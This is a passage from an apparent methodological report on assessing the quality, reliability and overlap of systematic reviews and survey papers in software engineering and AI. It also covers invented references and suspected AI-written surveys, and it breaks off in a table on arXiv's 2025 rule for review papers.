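The rules for combining groups leave gaps. For example, no row of the main table for rating reliability fits a review with a major weakness in its search and selection but none elsewhere. Usman and colleagues offer a stricter alternative that rates a review critically low if it has even one major weakness in selection, appraisal, synthesis or conflict of interest. They reason that a thorough synthesis can't make up for a poor search. They leave the choice to the assessor, who should decide before starting which groups matter most.

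QAISER's developers tried it on three reviews that had top marks on DARE and found further weaknesses in every one, for instance in how the reviewers had selected papers or extracted data. This is good evidence that DARE leaves a lot unchecked. But QAISER takes longer to use, and when it came out in 2023 only its developers had tested it on published reviews.

### Scores for AI-related reviews

AI-related reviews get middling scores on DARE and very poor ratings on AMSTAR 2. *Integrating Multi-Omics and Medical Imaging in Artificial Intelligence-Based Cancer Research* (Al Marouf, Rokne and Alhajj, 2025) rated reviews of AI systems that combine medical images with molecular data such as gene activity. The other two sets of reviews in the table come from *Machine Learning for Software Engineering* and *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks*.

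| Reviews | Published | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 on machine learning for software engineering | Up to mid-2022 | DARE, four questions | 57 scored below 2; 83 scored 2 or more |
| 30 on language models that write code | 2017–2025 | DARE, four questions | Average 2.45; 13 high, 8 medium, 9 low |
| 21 on AI in cancer research | Up to May 2025 | AMSTAR 2 | 13 critically low, 7 low, 1 moderate |

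The first study in the table used its scores to exclude the 57 reviews that scored below 2 out of 4. These were 41% of the reviews it had found, even though it had already removed informal surveys. The excluded reviews typically lacked explicit inclusion criteria, stated search sources or an appraisal of their studies. The threshold was low, since a review can score 2 with clear criteria and a good table of studies, even if the reviewers searched one database and didn't appraise the studies.

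Kitchenham and colleagues argued against using the scores to exclude reviews. A poor review can still be a good starting point if it cites all the relevant studies, and some low-scoring reviews were on topics that matter to practitioners and teachers. A tertiary study on language models for code kept all 30 of its reviews on the same grounds and noted the quality of each when drawing conclusions. Keeping weak reviews suits a tertiary study that maps topics, but there is more reason to drop them when the study repeats reviewers' claims about what works.

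The team also published the points for each question, which are more informative than the average:

| Question | 1 point | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| Search | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| Quality of the included studies | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| Details of each study | 18 | 11 | 1 |

Of the 30 reviews, 22 did not appraise whether the studies they covered were sound. Five of those 22 still scored 3, which the team counts as high quality. A reader told only that 13 of the 30 reviews are high quality would probably not guess this. Contaminated benchmarks and weak baselines are common in this literature, so the missing appraisals matter more than the average score suggests. One review scored zero on all four questions, although the team had already removed 28 for lacking a systematic approach.

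The cancer reviews look far worse, but part of the difference comes from the instrument, AMSTAR 2. It fits many of these reviews awkwardly because they describe ways of combining data and don't estimate the effect of a treatment. If Al Marouf and colleagues followed the usual rule, the seven reviews rated low had one critical flaw each, and the 13 rated critically low had at least two. Reviews of language models in health care did as badly, with 40 of 42 rated critically low. But some reviews do earn a high rating, including 22 of the 90 behind clinical guidelines on low back pain.

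Nobody has scored reviews of AI in medicine and reviews of AI in software engineering on the same instrument, so the evidence doesn't show that the medical reviews are worse. The reviews of language models for code would probably also score poorly on AMSTAR 2, because 22 of them did not appraise the studies they included, which AMSTAR 2 counts as a critical flaw.

### Whether scores have risen

*Machine Learning for Software Engineering* summarises the early tertiary studies in software engineering, which had mixed findings. Kitchenham and colleagues covered 2004 to 2008 and found that most reviewers followed no established method, but that reviews by those who followed the guidelines had improved. Da Silva and colleagues extended the period to 2009 and found more reviews on more topics, but their quality was still poor. Garousi and colleagues looked at reviews of software testing from 1994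 to 2015 and found slow improvement. They also found that informal surveys were the most common type and drew significantly more citations than systematic reviews or mapping studies, so authors had little incentive to do the extra work of a more systematic study.

Scores rose most clearly among mapping studies. *Landscaping Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* covers 210 of them, published from 2007 to August 2017, with an average score of 3.2 out of 5. The correlation between year and score was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

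Some of that rise may come from better reporting. Journal papers averaged 3.7 and conference papers 2.8. Conference papers are usually shorter, which leaves less room to describe a method. The gap was wide on appraisal, where 84 of the 102 conference papers scored zero, compared with 60 of the 102 journal papers. A mapping study can reasonably skip appraisal, so an assessor who uses all five questions deducts a point from many authors who did nothing wrong.

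The average quality score for reviews of machine learning in software engineering has been flat since 2014, but it covers only the 83 of 140 reviews that met the study's threshold of 2. No year's average could therefore fall below 2, which guaranteed the finding that quality was adequate every year. Quality across all 140 reviews could have risen or fallen unnoticed.

A later study gave reviews of language models for code an average score of 2.45 out of 4, within the range of 2 to 3 that it cites from earlier tertiary studies. The topics, assessors and scoring rules all changed over these two decades, so the figures can't show whether reviews got better or worse.

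### How differently assessors read the questions

Costal and colleagues examined 47 tertiary studies in software engineering, which they found in Scopus in January 2021. In 12 of them, the researchers did not assess the quality of the reviews. Four of these 12 teams argued that their way of selecting reviews was enough, for example because they used only certain venues or an index like Scopus.

The other 35 teams assessed the reviews in many different ways:

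| Choice | What the 35 teams did |
|---|---|
| Questions | 30 used a version of DARE, one adapted the original AMSTAR, and four wrote their own |
| Total | 27 combined the points, always with equal weights; five gave no total; three didn't explain their scoring |
| Points for each answer | 24 used three levels for every question; others used two levels, five, or a mixture |
| Detail | 23 published the points for every review and question |
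| Reasons | 14 justified their choice or adaptation of an instrument |

The teams used 181 criteria in total, which Costal and colleagues sorted into 31 kinds. Nearly all the teams used the four original DARE questions, but only 11 checked synthesis, one checked the protocol, and one checked whether the review listed its included and excluded studies. Most of the teams would therefore have noticed that the program-repair review did not appraise its studies, but hardly any would have checked for a protocol or a list of excluded studies, which it also lacks.

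Teams that use the same question may score it differently. A review based only on a search of four libraries gets half a point for its search under the rule in *Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, but a full point under the rule in *Landscaping Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, where four reputable libraries are enough. For a review near the edge of a band, that half point can change the rating from medium to high. The bands themselves can also be inconsistent. In the second study, the description of the method counts a score of 3.5 as high, but one of the results tables has a medium band that ends at 3.5 and a high band that starts there.

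*Current Practices in Quality Assessment of Systematic Reviews in Computing* (Kurdi, 2025) examined 97 tertiary studies from across computing and also found widely varying interpretations of the same criteria. Kurdi attributes this to a lack of concrete examples. An assessor checking whether a search was "adequate" has to decide what that means, and a few scored examples would remove much of the ambiguity.

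These two studies compare the written rules of different teams. The tertiary studies themselves report how often two people using the same rules agree. In *Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, one person scored the reviews and another checked the scores, and they agreed on 82%. They disagreed mostly about whether a review gave enough detail on its studies. Two people who separately scored the 210 mapping studies disagreed about roughly 40 of them, and a third person settled the disputes.

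For the reviews of language models for code, the lead author scored all 30, and two colleagues each rescored five. Agreement on the totals was very high, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.82. The lead author then scored the rest without a second check. The kappas were weighted, so small differences between scores lowered them only slightly. The sample was also very small. Two people who put one review in four into different bands would still agree on all five about a quarter of the time.

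Usman and colleagues reported their own disagreements in the most detail. Two pairs of them applied the 15 QAISER items to six reviews, for 90 comparisons. The two members of a pair gave the same answer in 67 (74%), differed by one step in 11, and gave opposite answers in 12. They disagreed most often on the need for the review, the protocol and the recommendations. Their overall ratings were closer. For reliability and for relevance, the two ratings were identical on three of the six reviews and one step apart on the other three.

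A one-step difference can still matter, since it separated "low" from "moderate" for one review. These assessors had written the instrument, so other people would probably agree less often. Readers should allow a margin of at least half a point either way for scores in a tertiary study where one person scored everything.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the total score. A total makes it easy to compare hundreds of reviews or plot them by year. Costal and colleagues wanted a clear rule for combining the points in QUASY, a broader instrument they outlined with criteria for steps that DARE leaves out, such as data extraction. Usman and colleagues reject totals. *Landscaping Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* acknowledges the main statistical objection, which is that "yes", "partly" and "no" are ranks, so the step from "no" to "partly" may not equal the step from "partly"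 to "yes". The study therefore relies mainly on how many reviews met each criterion, which is the safer figure to quote.

### Reviews that score themselves

Some authors score their own review with an instrument and publish the result. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, reviewed attacks on language models and assessed the risk each poses in education. They gave their review 4.5 out of 5 and described it as high-quality.

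They used five questions and the same bands as the study of mapping studies, but replaced DARE's question about the search with one about whether the review states its objective. They gave themselves a full point on that question. They had searched three databases, and they note that one of them, Scopus, already covers the other two. Under the usual rules, that search would earn half a point at most.

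They gave themselves a full point for defining inclusion and exclusion criteria. The inclusion criteria accept preprints, but the exclusion criteria rule out studies that aren't peer-reviewed, and most preprints aren't. An outside assessor who asked whether the criteria were appropriate would have noticed the conflict.

The review team gave itself half a point for quality appraisal because it had done the appraisal but not reported it. Readers can't check the appraisal, or tell which studies were weak and whether that affected the risk ratings. The paper counts are also unclear. The team had 816 papers left after checking titles and abstracts and removed 724 after reading further, which leaves 92. It reports 60 and attributes the drop to "meta-analyses", although the review doesn't pool any results.

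Using the search question instead of the objective lowers the score to 4. Giving no half point for an unreported appraisal lowers it to 3.5, which is still "high". On AMSTAR 2, the unreported appraisal alone would be a critical flaw, so the review could rate no better than "low".

A stricter instrument doesn't solve the problem. Al Marouf and colleagues, who rated 20 of 21 cancer reviews low or critically low, say their own review fully meets the AMSTAR 2 standards. Those standards require the methods to be settled before the review begins. Their protocol became public on 29 May 2025, but their search ran to 25 May, so the public record doesn't show that the plan came first. They also list funnel plots and subgroup analysis among their safeguards, but say elsewhere that the studies were too varied to combine.

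Authors who score their own review naturally give themselves credit for work they did but left out of the paper. They would do better to use the instrument as a checklist before submission, as Usman and colleagues suggest for QAISER. If they publish their answers, they should give the page where readers can find the evidence for each one, and somebody outside the team should do the rating.

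## Whether independent reviews of one question agree

Few studies have directly tested whether separate teams reviewing the same question find the same papers and reach the same answer, which a score on an appraisal instrument can't show. Most of these studies are from software engineering between 2010 and 2013.

### Two expert teams and one narrow question

MacDonell, Shepperd and colleagues (2010), in *How reliable are systematic reviews in empirical software engineering?*, split into two teams that both reviewed whether a company estimates software costs better from many companies' past projects or from its own. The question was much like the example in the guidelines by Kitchenham and Charters. The teams worked in different ways but found largely the same papers and gave similar answers. MacDonell and colleagues concluded that the systematic review is a robust method, at least when the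 question is well bounded and the reviewers have similar experience.

This was close to the easiest possible test. Only 11 papers were relevant, and members of the two teams had co-written five of them. People don't overlook their own papers, and they usually know who else works on such a narrow topic. The result shows that two reviews can agree, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reviews do.

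### Two maps of the same field

*On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2013) compared two mapping studies of research on testing software product lines, which are families of related programs built from shared parts. A team in Sweden did one, and a team in Brazil and the United States did the other. Neither team knew about the other, and both published in the same journal in 2011. Wohlin belonged to neither team and did most of the analysis. His five co-authors came from the two teams and explained how their teams had handled each paper.

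The teams searched differently. The Swedish team began with six papers it knew and snowballed to 24. It added 10 from the related-work sections of those papers, 19 from the proceedings of two conferences, and 11 from keyword searches. The Brazilian team turned nine detailed research questions into 18 search strings for five databases, then checked journals, conferences and reference lists. It examined 120 papers and kept 45.

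| | Swedish team | Brazilian team |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 64 | 45 |
| The other team also included them | 33 | 33 |
| The other team never found them | 21 | 4 |
| The other team found and rejected them | 10 | 1 |
| The other team's rules on dates or peer review ruled them out | 0 | 7 |

Together the teams included 76 different papers, and 33 of these (43%) are in both reviews. Without the seven papers that the Swedish team's rules excluded, the share is 33 of 69, or 48%.

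Most of the difference came from the searches. Of the 21 papers that the Brazilian team never found, six were in its databases, but its search strings probably used different words. The other 15 weren't in those databases. (The paper's text gives 16, but its breakdown adds up to 15.) Twelve of the 15 were available only as PDFs through Google Scholar. Better search strings could therefore have found at most six of the 21. In the reviews that Mourão and colleagues reconstructed, by contrast, the wording was a bigger problem than the databases.

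The Swedish team missed four papers, each for a different reason. The first never used the term "product line". The second was about checking programs without running them, which the team didn't count as testing. The third had a very general title, and the team overlooked the fourth.

The remaining differences came from judgement. Both teams had found 44 of the papers, but they disagreed about whether to include 11 of these (25%). The Swedish team rejected one because it was too similar to another paper and would have distorted the counts. The Brazilian team rejected the other ten, and its narrower research questions may explain some of those rejections.

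### How the teams classified the papers they shared

Both teams sorted their papers into the same six types of research, which Wieringa and colleagues had devised for another branch of software engineering. In each team, two people classified every paper and settled their disagreements. Even so, the two teams gave the same label to only 11 of the 33 papers that both had included.

| Type of research | What it means | Swedish team | Brazilian team |
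|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Somebody tried a solution in practice | 8 | 5 |
| Validation | Somebody tested a new solution in the laboratory | 8 | 3 |
| Solution proposal | The authors proposed a solution without testing it | 10 | 19 |
| Conceptual proposal | The authors offered a new way to structure the topic | 5 | 1 |
| Experience report | The authors described what happened in practice | 2 | 4 |
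| Opinion | The authors gave a personal view | 0 | 1 |

Wohlin and colleagues thought the agreement too low to justify a formal statistic, but one can be calculated from the totals in the table. Two teams assigning labels at random in these proportions would agree on about eight papers. The actual teams agreed on eleven, which is hardly better and gives a kappa of about 0.12. So having two people check each other inside a team, as many reviewers do when screening, doesn't guarantee that outsiders would make the same decisions. Colleagues who talk through their disagreements can settle on a shared reading of the categories that they never write down.

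For 10 of the 22 disputed papers, the Swedish team recorded a tested solution and the Brazilian team recorded only a proposal. The categories overlap, since one paper can both propose a tool and test it, so Wohlin and colleagues find the differences somewhat less worrying than the raw count suggests. But the differences affect the estimate of how much of the research has been tested, which is what a reader would most want to learn from such a map. For the same 33 papers, the Swedish team's figure is 48% and the Brazilian team's is 24%.

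The two teams' classifications by subject are almost impossible to compare. The Brazilian team assigned 130 labels in total to its 45 papers, nearly three each, while the Swedish team used different categories and usually gave a paper only one. Both teams called for more empirical research in their abstracts, but this is only weak agreement, because reviewers in nearly every field do the same.

Wohlin and colleagues ended with four conjectures for others to test:

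1. Experts who snowball from papers they know work more efficiently than a team that tries to find the perfect search string.
2. Two reviews won't find the same papers unless the topic is fairly narrow and the reviewers are experts in it.
3. Two reviews may still reach the same general conclusions from different papers.
4. Reviews aren't reliable in themselves. Their reliability depends on the topic, the reviewers, the search and the data in the primary studies.

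The evidence for the snowballing conjecture was mixed from the start. The Swedish team found more papers, but in an earlier test on three reviews, a strict snowballing procedure did worse in two. The conjecture about narrow topics fits the 2010 and 2013 comparisons, but MacDonell's teams had both a narrow question and expertise, so it is unclear which mattered more. Kitchenham, Brereton and colleagues (2011), in *Repeatability of systematic literature reviews*, examined expertise by having two novices independently review research on unit testing, the testing of small pieces of a program. Wohlin and colleagues conclude from this work that novices may not be well equipped to conduct reviews, which matters because many reviewers are research students.

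One pair of reviews is weak evidence for any general claim, and the two teams asked somewhat different questions. Wohlin and colleagues don't recommend giving up on systematic methods. If reviewers follow no stated procedure, nobody can investigate why two reviews differ.

### A mapping study compared with seven other reviews

In *Mapping study completeness and reliability*, Kitchenham, Brereton and Budgen (2012) mapped the empirical research on unit testing and on regression testing (rerunning tests after a program changes). They compared their results with an expert's review and with six mapping studies and systematic reviews on overlapping topics.

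Their mapping study identified more clusters of related studies than the expert had, but the comparison was uneven because they had used the expert's list of papers to improve their search. The systematic reviews on narrower topics were more complete than the mapping study, but also missed some studies that Kitchenham, Brereton and Budgen found. According to Wohlin and colleagues, the mapping study missed at least 10% of the relevant papers compared with the other reviews, and in some cases many more. Kitchenham, Brereton and Budgen thought that 90% might be the best anyone can expect, even from two reviews of the same question.

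They advise reviewers to use known papers from earlier reviews to refine and test their search strings. They also want reviewers who combine results in detail to list the candidates they rejected at the last stage. Using earlier reviews this way will probably make a new review more complete but less independent. If its conclusions then match those of the earlier reviews, the match is weaker evidence than a match between independent reviews would be.

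### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose two teams review research on program-repair tools. One includes 30 papers, the other 40, and 14 papers are in both. Together they include 30 + 40 − 14 = 56 different papers, so the overlap is 14 of 56, or 25%.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many papers neither team found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Here, the team with 40 papers found 14 of the other team's 30, or 47%. If it found 47% of all the relevant papers too, its 40 papers are 47% of the total:

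total = 30 × 40 ÷ 14 ≈ 86

Together the two teams found 56 of these, so neither found the other 30 or so. The estimate is based on few papers, so the true total could plausibly be from about 70 to 120.

The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that a paper one team finds is as likely as any other to turn up in the other team's search. Reviewers usually break this assumption by looking in the same places. Suppose there are 120 relevant papers, but both teams search the same databases, which contain only 60 of them. One team finds 30 of the 60 and the other finds 40. If they are independent within those databases, about 20 papers will be in both reviews, and the estimate will be 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60, which leaves out the 60 papers that are not in the databases. Famous papers also lower the estimate, because every team finds them, which raises the overlap.

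The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team searches mainly the ACM library and the other mainly IEEE Xplore, because they will find few of the same papers. It also happens if the teams define the topic differently, since each then leaves out papers that the other considers relevant.

For the two product-line reviews, excluding the seven papers that the Swedish team's rules didn't allow, the estimate is 64 × 38 ÷ 33, or about 74 papers. The teams found 69 between them, which suggests that both missed only about five. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams had access to an earlier review of the same topic. The 48% overlap understates how well the two reviews agree, mainly because the Brazilian review was much smaller. The Swedish review contained 33 of the Brazilian team's 38 comparable papers.

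### Overlap among several reviews

Authors of umbrella reviews often measure overlap with the corrected covered area (CCA):

CCA = (N − r) ÷ (rc − r)

Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of different primary studies in them, and N is the total number of inclusions, so a study in three reviews counts three times. The top of the fraction is the number of repeat inclusions, and the bottom is what that number would be if every review included every study. For the two program-repair reviews, the result is (70 − 56) ÷ (112 − 56) = 25%, the same as before.

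*Targeted Therapies in Generalized Myasthenia Gravis*, an umbrella review of treatments for a muscle disease, covers ten reviews that include 30 different studies a total of 118 times. The corrected covered area is (118 − 30) ÷ (300 − 30), or 32.6%. A variant of the formula subtracts "structural zeros" from the denominator. These are cases where a review couldn't have included a study, usually because the study came out after the review. Subtracting the seven papers that the Swedish team's rules excluded raises the figure for the product-line reviews from 43% to 48%.

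*Digital Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior Interventions for Community-Living Adults* sets out the usual convention, in which overlap is slight up to 5%, moderate up to 10%, high up to 15%, and very high above that. These labels suit someone who wants to avoid counting the same evidence twice. An overlap of 25% is "very high" by this convention, but it is a poor result if the question is whether two teams can find the same literature.

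Average overlap across many reviews also hides differences between pairs. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* reports a corrected covered area of 17.8% for reviews of models that predict high blood pressure, including one review about machine learning. Two of the reviews shared 68% of their studies, while two narrower ones shared little with the rest. The umbrella reviewers counted each primary study once, relied more on recent and careful reviews, and didn't treat overlapping reviews as independent confirmation. They also repeated the synthesis without two reviews that had mixed in models for detecting existing disease, and their main conclusions held.

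### AI topics with many reviews

There are many surveys of explainable AI, the study of methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer. Löfström (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, could say only that the surveys examined covered between 739 and 2,750 different articles. The lower figure assumes the greatest possible overlap between surveys, and the higher one assumes none. This range is too wide to tell whether the surveys cover mostly the same articles or mostly different ones.

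*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares surveys by the methods they mention instead of the papers they cite. It collects 30 surveys published since 2022, which together cover more than 100 algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appear in fewer than five surveys, and 91% in fewer than ten. Even if every algorithm appeared in as many surveys as these figures allow, the corrected covered area would be only about 20%, and the real figure is probably much lower. The surveys had different scopes, so this isn't a test of whether reviewers of one question agree. But a newcomer who reads one survey will probably learn the few best-known methods and a selection of others that the next survey won't repeat.

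The number of reviews in education has grown quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) lists ten earlier syntheses, which included widely varying numbers of studies. Most focused on academic performance, and none combined the evidence on how students interact.

The meta-analyses of ChatGPT by Wang and Fan and by Deng and colleagues share 31 of their 82 studies, or about 38%. Teams that pool many of the same unfair comparisons will make much the same error, so their reviews can agree and both be wrong.

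Reviews of language models in medicine are harder to compare because many reviewers don't list their studies properly. Yarar and colleagues couldn't calculate the corrected covered area for their 42 reviews. Some reviewers gave the number of studies they had included but cited only some of them. Where the included studies could be identified, each seemed to appear in only one review. Five of the reviews, all from 2024, covered the concerns of plastic surgeons, and they included 175, 96, 53, 34 and 32 studies. The largest and smallest both focused on ChatGPT. Their questions may have differed in ways that explain the gap, but readers would need both lists of studies to find out.

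Even large reviews may be impossible to compare. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* describes two reviews of language models in medicine. Busch and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and report that 87.6% of them found the models' answers incomplete or incorrect. Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 and report that only 5% used data from real patient care. These figures measure different things, so they neither contradict nor confirm each other.

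Matching studies by question would help. *Harnessing AI in prosthodontics and implant dentistry*, an umbrella review, calculated the overlap among 11 reviews, both overall and for each dental task covered by at least two reviews with data. It gave no figure where different criteria made it impossible to match the studies reliably.

### Whether different papers lead to different conclusions

Two reviews often support the same broad conclusion even when they include different papers. Wohlin and colleagues cite a comparison by Jalali and Wohlin, in which database searching and snowballing produced somewhat different sets of papers but comparable findings. Similarly, shortening the searches of Cochrane reviews rarely reversed a conclusion.

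Reviews that share papers can also reach different conclusions. Wohlin and colleagues mention a review of telemedicine reviews by Ekeland and colleagues, who found that reviewers with partly the same papers disagreed about whether telemedicine works. The reviewers may have judged costs and benefits differently. The Swedish and Brazilian teams likewise classified their shared papers differently.

How much it matters that two reviews include different papers depends on the claim. "Researchers have proposed many tools and tested few" would probably still hold if a review missed half the papers, as long as the missing half isn't unusual. But the fraction in "A quarter of the tools have been tested" might change with a different reviewer, even if the papers were the same. A reader with two reviews of one topic can learn a lot by comparing how they describe the papers they share. Differences there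 come from how the reviewers read or categorized the papers, so a better search won't fix them.

### How quickly AI reviews go out of date

Two good reviews of an AI topic may also disagree because one is a year older. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI reviews go out of date. But if the number of papers on a topic doubles every year, a review whose search is 16 months old, as the search for *GUEST* was when it came out, can cover at most 40% of the papers now available. Two years after the search, it can cover at most 25%.

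The systems change as well as the literature. Yarar and colleagues updated their search in February 2026 and published their umbrella review in May. Of the 42 reviews they covered, nine are from 2023, 27 from 2024 and six from 2025, and 15 deal only with ChatGPT. The reviewers' concerns included that ChatGPT 3.5 had no training data from after September 2021 and couldn't use the internet. Chatbots with web search have since removed much of that problem. A weakness that researchers saw in 2023 can therefore pass through a review and then an umbrella review, and still look like recent evidence to a reader in 2026.

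In such a review, figures for accuracy or invented references may go out of date when a company releases a new model, but questions about patients' consent or who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake remain. To judge claims about performance, a reader needs to know which model versions the primary studies tested, because neither the publication date nor the search date shows how old those systems are.

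## Judging a survey paper that reports no method

Most survey papers in machine learning don't state a method, so readers can't rerun the search or compare the paper with a protocol. Readers can still learn a lot from a good survey, but they have to check it in other ways, and it can't support some kinds of claim.

### What a survey paper can support

Imagine a survey of program-repair tools that contains these four sentences:

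| Sentence in the survey | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|
| "Some tools look up similar past fixes before they write a new one." | The papers cited for it |
| "Repair tools fall into three families." | The three definitions and a few known tools to sort |
| "Most tools do badly on bugs that span several files." | Every relevant study, or a fair sample of them |
| "Nobody has tested these tools inside a company." | A search that would have found such a test |

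The sentences about past fixes and the three families can be reliable even if the authors chose their papers informally, but the claims about "most tools" and "nobody" also depend on papers the authors may never have seen.

Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, set out the case for expert surveys, which they count among "narrative reviews". An expert can bring together studies that used very different methods, explain how the ideas developed, and suggest where the field might go. Experts may also know things that no search string finds, such as which results other teams failed to repeat or which benchmark the field no longer trusts.

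Such papers can be influential. In Smyth and Cunningham's analysis of nearly 17 million articles from 2000 to 2024, narrative reviews made up 2.3% of all articles but 8.3% of the most cited 1% for their field and year. An overview of deep learning by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton topped a list of the most cited reviews of 2013 to 2017. Citations are evidence that people used these papers, but not that the papers were fair.

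Experts who write surveys have favourite methods and rivals as well as knowledge, and may leave out a good paper because they dislike its approach. A skewed selection also affects who gets credit, because reviews draw some citations away from the original papers they cover. It is safer to use a survey for its vocabulary and arrangement of ideas, and to rely on primary studies or a systematic review for evidence of what works.

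### Checking the references

The quickest check is whether the cited papers exist. Language models sometimes make up references, and authors who don't look them up publish them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections, including arXiv. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the excess over that earlier rate. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv papers and 1.91% in SSRN, a repository for social science and law. The team estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trend to August continued.

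The 0.39% rate of invented references covers reviews and other papers together, but survey papers are more likely to contain one because they cite more. At that rate, a paper with 40 references would contain 0.16 invented ones on average, and a survey with 200 would contain 0.78. Computer science also had a markedly higher rate than most fields.

Other researchers have counted invented references at particular conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers (about 1%) accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In computing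 education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 invented references in 14 papers. The number at the SIGCSE technical symposium rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. These are all minimum counts, because the researchers included only cases they could confirm.

Peer review doesn't remove most invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators.

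Checking a few references at random is likely to catch invented ones only when a survey has many of them. If 10 of a survey's 200 references are invented, a reader who looks up 20 will find at least one about two times in three. If only two are invented, the chance falls to about one in five, and having only a few is more typical. In the arXiv papers, the share with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Readers should therefore look up every reference behind a claim they plan to use. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, because the title of a real paper may be misspelled or the paper may be missing from the database.

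A survey can also cite a real paper that doesn't say what the survey claims. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on a topic in meteorology. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from uploaded documents, quoted a sentence and credited it to a real article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, and the article had no page with the number given. Readers can catch an error like this only by opening the cited paper.

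### Checking what the survey covers and adds

To check coverage, a reader needs a list of important papers from another source, such as an older survey by different people, a course reading list or a colleague. Important papers from the middle of a topic's history are a better test than the most famous ones, which nearly every author or chatbot would include. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find articles, together they found 78% of those published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. In a field as young as research on language models, the middle may be only three or four years ago.

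A reader should also ask what the survey adds to earlier ones. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* mentions more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, that appeared within about a month. A useful new survey names earlier surveys and explains how it differs from them. If a survey doesn't do this, a reader can compare its section headings with theirs. Several suspected AI-written surveys of vision transformers, a type of image model, had nearly the same sections, such as "Backbone Architectures". Grouping the models by how they save computation would have given readers something new.

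The last check is whether the authors favour their own work. Leading researchers can hardly avoid citing themselves, so the number of self-citations shows little. A survey's authors might have written 15 of its 150 references, which is reasonable for a well-known group. But if those 15 papers also supply half of the methods the survey recommends, the reader should check whether a survey by another group ranks those methods as highly. The reader can also check whether the authors mention any weaknesses in their own methods.

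### The growth in surveys and how researchers flag AI writing

Surveys are multiplying faster than other papers. In Smyth and Cunningham's data, yearly output between 2000 and 2024 grew 2.6-fold for regular papers, 4.4-fold for narrative reviews, and 40-fold for systematic reviews, which started from a much smaller base. Computer science was among the fields where reviews gained share fastest.

*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community* argues that much of the recent growth comes from AI. The title refers to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't get in. Its six authors collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022. They then looked for signs of AI writing:

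| Sign | What they found | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from an AI-text detector | The average rose after 2022 | Editing by AI, or a detector that misreads formal prose |
| More than three surveys in a month by an author with fewer than two collaborators | More such authors each year | Somebody posting several years' work at once |
| Phrases such as "as an AI language model" | Several matches | A survey about chatbots that quotes one |
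| Shared references between surveys of similar topics | Over 60% after 2022, under 40% before | Narrower topics with a few papers that everyone cites |
| Similar abstracts | Similarity rose from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023 | A shift towards the same few topics |

None of these signs proves that AI wrote a particular survey. The overlap figures come from small samples, and the six researchers acknowledge that detectors produce false positives. They want a high score to lead to closer reading, not automatic rejection. They also ran two other detectors, and both showed scores rising faster after 2022. But one also showed a 23% rise between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something besides chatbots was raising the scores.

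Detectors may also mistake reviews for AI writing more often than other papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran two detection methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT. One method, which estimates the share of AI writing in a group of papers from the adjectives they use, attributed 13.1% of the reviews to AI but only 1.9% of the other papers. Elazar and Antoniak corrected its later estimates for this bias. The other method, the commercial detector Pangram, flagged none of these papers. A reader who suspects a particular survey will usually learn more from its references than from a detector.

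### arXiv's rule on reviews

On 31 October 2025, arXiv became stricter about reviews in computer science. According to its statement, *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv will now consider a review article or position paper (one that argues for an opinion) in that category only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. HKUST Library reports that moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, and that arXiv made the change because generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", in arXiv's words. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many of the reviews were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

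arXiv published no figures to support the rule, so Elazar and Antoniak tested the reasoning. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews (including position papers) and others from the title and abstract, which is also what arXiv's first filter uses. They then ran Pangram on a sample of 100 computer science papers from each month.

| Computer science papers on arXiv, 2025 | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
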